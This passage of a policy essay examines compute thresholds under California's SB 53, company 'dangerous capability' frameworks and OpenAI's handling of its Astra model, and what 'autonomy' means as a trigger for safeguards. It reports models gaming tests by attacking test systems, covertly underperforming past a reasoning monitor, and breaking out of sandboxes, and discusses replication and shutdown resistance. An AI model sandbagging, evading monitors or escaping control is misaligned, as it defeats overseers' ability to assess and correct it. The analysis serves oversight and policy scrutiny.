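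Developers can also use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run rather than more capable. By the usual scaling formulas, a model with 600 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens should perform about as well as one with 200 billion parameters and 108 trillion tokens. The larger model takes 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the smaller one 1.3 × 10^26. A developer might still prefer the smaller one because it costs a third as much to run, and the savings add up over billions of questions. Under SB 53, only the smaller model is a frontier model, although neither is more dangerous.

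Distillation works in the opposite direction, because the small model inherits ability from a large one, but its compute total starts from zero and excludes the large model's training. Under SB 53, this distinguishes distillation from quantization (storing each parameter with less precision) and pruning (removing the parameters that matter least), though the Center for Data Innovation lists all three together. The law adds the compute of later modifications to that of the original run, so a pruned version of a frontier model arguably keeps the original's total and stays over the threshold.

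Training compute also excludes the computing a model does when it answers. Reasoning models write out long workings before they reply, and they generally do better on hard problems when they can write more. A model with a trillion active parameters does about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it produces. A reply with 50,000 tokens of working takes about 10^17 operations, and a billion such replies take 10^26, the amount of training compute at which SB 53 begins to apply. Two customers can run identical weights and get very different abilities from them if one allows a thousand times as much computing per question, but the model's legal status stays the same.

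All of this happens in the ordinary course of business. A separate problem is that a company could use some of the same techniques deliberately to stay under a threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had already asked for a lower threshold before these disclosures. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 recommended federal rules for developers of models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

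The stakes would be higher under Anthropic's proposal than under SB 53. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the rules to four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would let governments block a model's deployment and impose penalties tied to worldwide revenue.

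A draft bill leaked in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the bill's last edit to 29 September and reports the same compute line with a $500 million revenue test. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and criticises his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

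In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked whether the bill's proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff, and that established laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

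The figure of 10^27 may be accurate for the largest runs at some companies, but it is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure as a description of leading models in general. If several of the most capable models of 2026 took less than 10^26 to train, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of the frontier, not a hundred.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore cost something like $10 million in 2024 and costs less now, so many start-ups can afford one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A law that used only that threshold would indeed cover many Silicon Valley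 companies.

Anthropic's proposal also has a company-size test. A start-up with little revenue would be exempt unless it spent a hundred times the price of that training run every year. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a critical analysis from a Chinese business site, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both criteria. That looks like an undercount, because Epoch's 2025 list already included models above 10^25 from Nvidia and ByteDance, and both companies are surely large enough. Even so, the true number is probably around ten, a small fraction of the companies in Silicon Valley.

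The word "eventually" in Sacks's objection still has some force. The dollar amounts are fixed, and AI-derived revenue will grow at ordinary software companies as they put AI into everything they sell. Much would then depend on whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model has "developed" it. If so, a firm with $600 million in AI-related sales and a modest fine-tuning project could find itself alongside OpenAI. A bill could deal with this in a sentence, by counting only the compute that the company itself used, as California's definition of a frontier developer does. (That would also import the gap in which two companies build a frontier model between them and neither is responsible for it.)

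Huxiu makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill's narrowness protects the incumbents. They already have the safety teams and reporting systems it would require, while a challenger would have to pay for them all at once when it crossed the threshold. Sacks and Huxiu agree about who would find compliance hardest but disagree about how many companies would have to comply. The size test is a good answer to Sacks, but it doesn't address Huxiu's objection, and it exempts a small company with a dangerous model however low the compute threshold is set.

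### Is compute still a good first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted compute to be an initial filter, followed by evaluations and risk assessments of the models it caught. They did not think it should decide which safeguards a model needs.

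California's legislature has similar preferences. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the part of SB 53 that sets up the yearly review, favours definitions that people can apply before training begins and that others can verify. Narrowness also appeals to critics of regulation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes the present thresholds as clear but argues that the definition of "frontier" could be better.

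Most of these advantages still hold, given the evidence from 2026. A developer can still easily work out its own compute total, and nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists. Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to know in advance, as the worked example showed, but a company that ends its first run at 9 × 10^25 can see that it is close to the threshold. Verification has always been weaker than it sounds. A regulator with access to a company's hardware records could check a figure, but an outsider working from benchmark scores will often be wrong by a factor of two or more, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

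The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened the most, and how much this matters depends on how the law uses it. Across a wide range, the correlation still holds well enough. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP will not compete with one trained with 10^26. But close to the legal threshold, a regulator can infer very little about a model's capability from its training compute.

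For a first filter, missing a capable model is a more serious error than flagging too many models. A medical screening test that flags a healthy patient wastes money on a scan, but the scan corrects the error, whereas a sick patient the test misses never gets a scan. Epoch's projections describe too many models being flagged, which later evaluations can correct if the regulator has enough staff. McCandlish's disclosure describes models being missed. If the filter is meant to select the most capable models for closer evaluation, the 10^26 threshold has begun to fail, and making the later evaluation stricter won't catch the models the threshold misses.

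That is an argument against the number more than against using compute as the measure. Epoch's estimates for the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025 run from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would probably cover their successors, though McCandlish's statement doesn't settle whether it would. California may also come to rely less on the threshold. The recommendations its governor announced in November include baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature takes "all" literally, compute would determine only who has the heavier duties.

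Lowering the threshold offsets algorithmic progress for a while. Based on the same estimates, a tenfold cut makes up for about four years of progress if the rate is 1.8-fold a year, but less than a year and a half if it is 5.3-fold.

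## What does "dangerous capability" mean when it decides whether a model may be released?

Compute thresholds can at best identify which models should be tested. What happens after the tests depends mostly on the developer's own safety framework, which uses some version of the term "dangerous capability" as its trigger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each rewritten their frameworks since 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model at the top of its scale for the first time and released it two days later.

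### The research sense

Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the research sense of the term in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They called tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of whether it would "alignment evaluations". By extreme harm they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

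The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, acquiring weapons, persuasion and building other AI systems. It recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming the model was misused or badly aligned. Safeguards therefore don't affect whether a model counts as dangerous. A model that can help with a weapon still has that capability even if it refuses every request, since a user might get round the refusals and someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

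Calling a capability "dangerous" in a company's safety framework can delay a product, whereas doing so in a research paper has no such effect. The company therefore has to decide how much ability counts as dangerous and what it must do once a model has that much. It can change either decision without changing the other.

### OpenAI's framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model got one grade without its safeguards and another with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. Release therefore depended on the model and its safeguards together, which was already somewhat different from how researchers used "dangerous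 capability".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, lowered some thresholds and raised others. In the 2023 version, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Nobody could have shown that a model met this standard, because nobody can test all software. The 2025 version requires the model to do this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet and so makes the rule stricter for OpenAI. In both versions, a model could also be Critical if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from the time, still described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high".

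The thresholds for biology mostly rose. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon counted as Critical, but the 2025 definition of Critical left this out, so such a model would only be High. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds, and dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, calls that argument unconvincing.

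In one of the biological changes, the 2025 version measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, each increase could be too small to cross the threshold, even if the total increase over many releases was large.

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed more. OpenAI abolished the second grade and called its old method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses the test questions will get a low grade even if a determined attacker could get the answers out of it. Since 2025 the label has depended on capability alone, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended, and OpenAI asks separately whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High model needs such safeguards before release, and a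 Critical model needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development" of a Critical model.

The new arrangement is more logical but sets no fixed standard for release. The 2023 rules required safeguards to bring a Critical model down two grades before release, while the 2025 rules require them to be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally left out the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The framework gives several pages of examples for High models but none for Critical ones.

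### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework, set up AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it showed early signs of autonomy, or if access to it would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than it would be without such a model. If Anthropic could not get the matching safeguards ready in time, it would pause training.

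In October 2024 Anthropic made the thresholds more specific. The threshold for weapons of mass destruction became the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use one. That revision kept the commitment to pause, but Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The February version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In August the company published a 186-page report and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in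 the report.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Early-warning tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the 2024 version, if the alert came before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols. By 2025, the framework called for a response plan that "may" involve a hold.

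Its thresholds have also changed. In the February 2025 version, a model met the main cyber threshold if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In the September 2025 version, a model met it if its help would add expected harm on a severe scale. The later wording is closer to what "dangerous capability" is meant to capture, since a tenfold saving on a rare and difficult attack may not matter much. However, expected harm is harder for testers to measure directly.

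That September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The same model could therefore count as having a dangerous capability under one company's policy but not the other's.

All three companies have made their thresholds more precise or more realistic. Over the same period, each has replaced a firm promise about what it would do at the threshold with something that leaves more to its judgment. The second change is easier to miss because the label on the model stays the same.

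### From "has the capability" to "cannot rule it out"

One clear success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but testers can show that it lacks one only by trying every reasonable way to bring the capability out, including better prompts, extra tools and further training, and failing each time. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards on that basis. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not clearly rule out the need, which it had done for every earlier model.

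OpenAI adopted the same practice. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model released in September, describes a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. The alert threshold is 80 per cent, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused to answer many questions. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent, an upper limit on what Astra knew. Astra ended up above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology, while noting that laboratory studies might eventually change the conclusion.

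"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, but it means that "High", which used to describe the model, may now partly describe the tests used. When a model gets full marks on an easy test, the company can no longer use that test to rule out a dangerous capability. A company with only easy tests will therefore reach the threshold sooner than a company with an identical model and harder tests. A company that tests carelessly may also rule out a capability when it should not.

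The standard also needs some indication of how much doubt is enough to keep evaluators from ruling out a capability. OpenAI gives no probability, so it is unclear whether evaluators who see a one-in-twenty chance that a model can do what the threshold describes have ruled it out. Its 2025 framework leaves the question to "holistic judgment", so the answer can depend on who is judging.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. These arrangements have hardly changed since 2023. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Google DeepMind uses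 internal councils. Outsiders may run tests and give advice but have no vote.

### Astra, August to September 2026

The 2023 framework included an imaginary case much like Astra's. In it, a new prompting technique reveals that OpenAI's next model will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to High and an outside auditor has confirmed this.

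On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

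On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023 and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

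The Critical threshold caused only part of the slowdown. It led to the controls of 7 August, the extra monitoring, and the suspension of Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other models.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-supervised trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

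OpenAI applied the label even though the evidence left room to argue against it. The first browser attack succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that, according to the system card, lacked some of the protections in the public release. Irregular, an outside security firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One browser and one operating system are also arguably not "many" critical systems.

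In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It first limited access to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

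| | December 2023 rules for a Critical model | April 2025 rules for a Critical model | OpenAI's handling of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the grade to high or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard; safeguards throughout development | Paused work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest |
| Release | Only if safeguards reduce the grade to medium or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model in stages |
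| Alignment | "Dependable evidence" that the model will not start critical-risk tasks uninstructed | No specific test for Critical models | Better test results than the previous model, plus monitoring |
| Outside check | Independent audits of grades and safeguards | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and they are available | Outside tests, with the decision left to OpenAI |

### Did the threshold work?

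There is a good case that it did. OpenAI applied its own label to a valuable product even though the evidence was debatable, accepted delays and heavy monitoring costs, and restricted the most dangerous uses. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Axios reports her view that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and doesn't require a fixed delay. The published rules never banned the release of a Critical model outright, and the 2023 version even suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might be an adequate safeguard.

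The opposing case starts with OpenAI's 2025 statement that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Instead, it announced the revision eleven days after finding that one might be, and it was still using the 2025 wording when it released the model. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard that was supposed to exist before development could continue. It wrote the standard when it already had a finished model to judge by it, which made the standard hard to fail.

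How far this broke the 2025 rules depends on the word "specified", and more than one reading is plausible. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had settled the new standard. But the company imposed stricter controls as soon as it thought the model might be Critical, and it could argue that it specified the standard that same day. It could also argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal designation on 1 September, when the safeguards were already in place.

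It is uncertain whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rules, because OpenAI no longer grades models with their safeguards in place. To earn a medium grade, the safeguarded model would have had to be unable to produce serious attacks on hardened targets. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to break its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters back up these refusals.

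The old alignment requirement would probably have been harder to meet. OpenAI deliberately gave the models chances to cheat by attacking the systems around a test. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of trials and Astra never did. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concedes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company would probably be unable to detect it reliably. This does not mean that Astra was hiding anything, but good behaviour in tests is now weaker evidence than it used to be, and calling it "dependable" seems too strong.

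OpenAI did not relax the "Critical" threshold as Astra approached it, and if anything it read the wording against its own interest. But sixteen months earlier it had relaxed the consequence of reaching that threshold, when it replaced the two-grade reduction with a judgment about sufficiency. On balance, "Critical" worked well as a warning but less well as a limit on release.

The term still has meaning, because it separated Astra from Sol and led OpenAI to treat them differently. But Critical is the highest level, and Astra's successors will presumably all be Critical in cybersecurity. Unless OpenAI adds another level, the label will soon fail to distinguish a model like Astra from a far more dangerous one.

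### When a rival goes first

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2023 version had no such clause.

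Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose rush to develop AI threatened catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. Under the looser October 2024 version, Anthropic might reduce its requirements if another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In 2026, Anthropic used the argument about rivals as a reason to drop its pause commitment altogether. Google DeepMind's clause, added in February 2025, is the broadest of the three. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

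The reasoning behind these clauses is sound up to a point, since a careful company protects hardly anyone by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless company has already made available to everybody. But every developer can reason this way about every other. If two companies each promise only to remain a little safer than the other, and one misjudges its rival's safeguards and loosens its own, the other then has grounds to loosen too. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race to loosen safeguards. It should slow one down, but it depends on accurate knowledge of what competitors do in private.

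Under these clauses, what a developer must do once a model meets a trigger term such as "Critical" can also depend on what the least careful company in the field has released, even though that release doesn't change the model's abilities.

OpenAI did not invoke its clause in its announcements about Astra, but competitors' models could have affected the decision without it. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic had released a restricted version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in April and a safer version in June. If the group took Mythos into account, it could have accepted weaker safeguards for Astra than it otherwise would have, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. There is no public evidence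 that this happened, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it had.

### Company wording with the force of law

California's SB 53 leaves the definition of "dangerous capability" to developers. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company breaks its own rules, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the company's definition has legal force until the company changes it.

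This arrangement has advantages. No legislature could have drafted a good test for Critical cyber capability in 2023, and OpenAI's first attempt referred to all the software in the world. OpenAI could correct that in its next version without waiting for a new bill, as a legislature would have had to. SB 53 also makes it riskier for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it.

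But a company with several safety documents can choose which one serves as its framework under the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. Its highest level for cyber-offence, Tier 3, repeats the Critical wording almost exactly but omits the instruction to halt development. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until additional measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Treating a threshold as crossed when OpenAI cannot rule it out appears only as an example of the company's past practice.

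The legal document is stronger in some respects. It has no clause about adjusting safeguards to match a rival's. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice includes and which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, where it was called "persuasion". However, OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has set no thresholds for it.

OpenAI's promise to halt is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach and says includes practices beyond what the law requires. SB 53 probably does not require OpenAI to keep that promise, because on the most natural reading the duty to comply applies to the document OpenAI chose, its governance framework. A lawyer for the state could reply that the governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details and presents the two together as an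 account of OpenAI's practices. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a promise the company never intended to keep.

A law of this kind gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. A company that promises to "halt further development" can be caught breaking that promise. But to prove that safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the Attorney General would have to challenge a technical judgment using evidence held mostly by the company. OpenAI may not have had this in mind when it wrote the governance framework, which also had to satisfy the European code. But every large developer has this incentive, and it grows as penalties rise.

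The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but did not specify in detail how to comply. Companies responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became the normal signs of a law-abiding employer. Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such measures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what the law means.

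AI companies have begun to do something similar. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two kinds of safety report, and Meta's as an influence on its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", most of which the same few companies have developed. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's governance framework and helps decide which ones are needed, with industry best practice as one consideration.

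The comparison with employment discrimination law is imperfect because employers took decades to shape the meaning of "discrimination" through the courts, whereas California let AI companies define a dangerous capability from the start. Employees could also sue, which gave judges many opportunities to examine whether a company's procedures worked, though they often declined to. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so courts may rarely get to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means.

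## What does "autonomy" mean when it triggers safeguards?

California law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Nothing in that definition depends on the level, because a system with hardly any autonomy still counts as AI. In company safety frameworks and Pentagon policy the level matters a great deal, but the word has at least four meanings there:

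- working for a long time without human direction
- surviving and making copies of itself on computers that its developer doesn't control
- carrying out the research that produces better AI
- selecting military targets and attacking them

A system can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in the others. A coding agent that works alone for twenty hours may be unable to rent a server and keep itself running there. A ship's defensive gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles cannot do research. Engineers grade self-driving cars on a common scale, but AI developers each write their own definitions of autonomy.

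### From copying itself to doing research

Some of the earliest autonomy tests for language models were about replication. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The testers let GPT-4 run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, phishing a particular person, and hiring people online for small jobs. They found it ineffective at replicating, but they had not trained it specifically for the tasks.

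Later that year, Megan Kinniment and colleagues from the same team called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model has it if it can acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new obstacles. The team worried that nobody might be able to shut down such a model. Their four test agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks.

Anthropic made this ability a trigger in its first policy, in September 2023. A model reached level 3 for autonomy if it succeeded about half the time on a set of tasks that included writing a simple worm, a program that spreads itself.

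OpenAI's 2023 framework used a broader term, "model autonomy." A model was Critical in this category if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human instruction, copy its own weights out past OpenAI's security, or conduct AI research entirely by itself. The High grade concerned only machine-learning engineering, but the Critical grade covered abilities that call for different safeguards. For example, tighter security makes it harder for a model to escape, but it does nothing about a model that is speeding up research inside the company.

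In 2025 OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three categories. One is a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. The other two are research categories, which have no thresholds or firm duties.

| Ability | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | What follows in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | High or Critical "model autonomy" | Tracked category: "AI self-improvement" | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
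| Surviving and copying itself | Critical "model autonomy" | Research category: "autonomous replication and adaptation" | Potential response: make it a tracked category |
| Working for long periods without direction | No threshold of its own | Research category: "long-range autonomy" | Potential response: a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |

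OpenAI explained that the three abilities need different tests, and that it did not yet understand well enough how the two research categories could lead to severe harm. Both points are reasonable, and the new terms are clearer, but the split also removed a restriction on developing models that can survive and replicate on their own. The 2023 rules would have barred OpenAI from continuing to develop such a model unless safeguards brought its grade down. The response listed in the 2025 rules is to start tracking the ability.

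The definition of replication also became narrower. The model must now be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be able to do all this without using an ability from a tracked category. A model that broke into servers to copy itself would be using its cyber ability, so OpenAI would deal with it under cybersecurity. This avoids double counting, but it means the replication category covers only models that can spread without much hacking, perhaps by paying for servers with the proceeds of fraud.

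Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. It replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would need more testing but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own.

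The shift in attention to research was reasonable because models were improving quickly at the relevant tasks, and a model that accelerates research can make a developer's risk assessments out of date without leaving the developer's servers. But "autonomy" refers to different dangers in a framework from 2023 than in one from 2025.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. The new coding model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

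The allegation concerned one row of a table in the 2025 framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. An entry in the neighbouring column, which lists risks, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and describes models that could get round OpenAI's monitoring and the closed environments in which it runs them.

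The Midas Project reads the instruction as unconditional, so the model needed the safeguards because it was High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says the condition in the risk column carries over, so only a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy needs them. It called its own wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

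The table's layout supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant to address a risk in the next column, and the only entry in that next column that concerns misalignment is the one about long-range autonomy. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model that cannot act for long without direction has less opportunity to do damage.

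Two other parts of the framework count against OpenAI's reading. First, the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area, so on OpenAI's reading the cyber instruction adds little. Second, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. Limited autonomy would then be a way to meet the requirement rather than a reason to skip it, and OpenAI would have to make that case in a safeguards report that its Safety Advisory Group reviews. The Midas Project's reading fits the document better, although a court could reasonably disagree. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

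Even if its reading is right, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough for a serious cyberattack. But one of the two tests for High cyber capability is whether a model can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule this out. It is hard to see how a company that cannot rule out automated attacks can be confident that the model cannot carry out an attack unaided.

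The test results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it failed the simulations that required the most skill at evading defences. It also solved none of a separate set of challenges from the security firm Irregular, which test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages.

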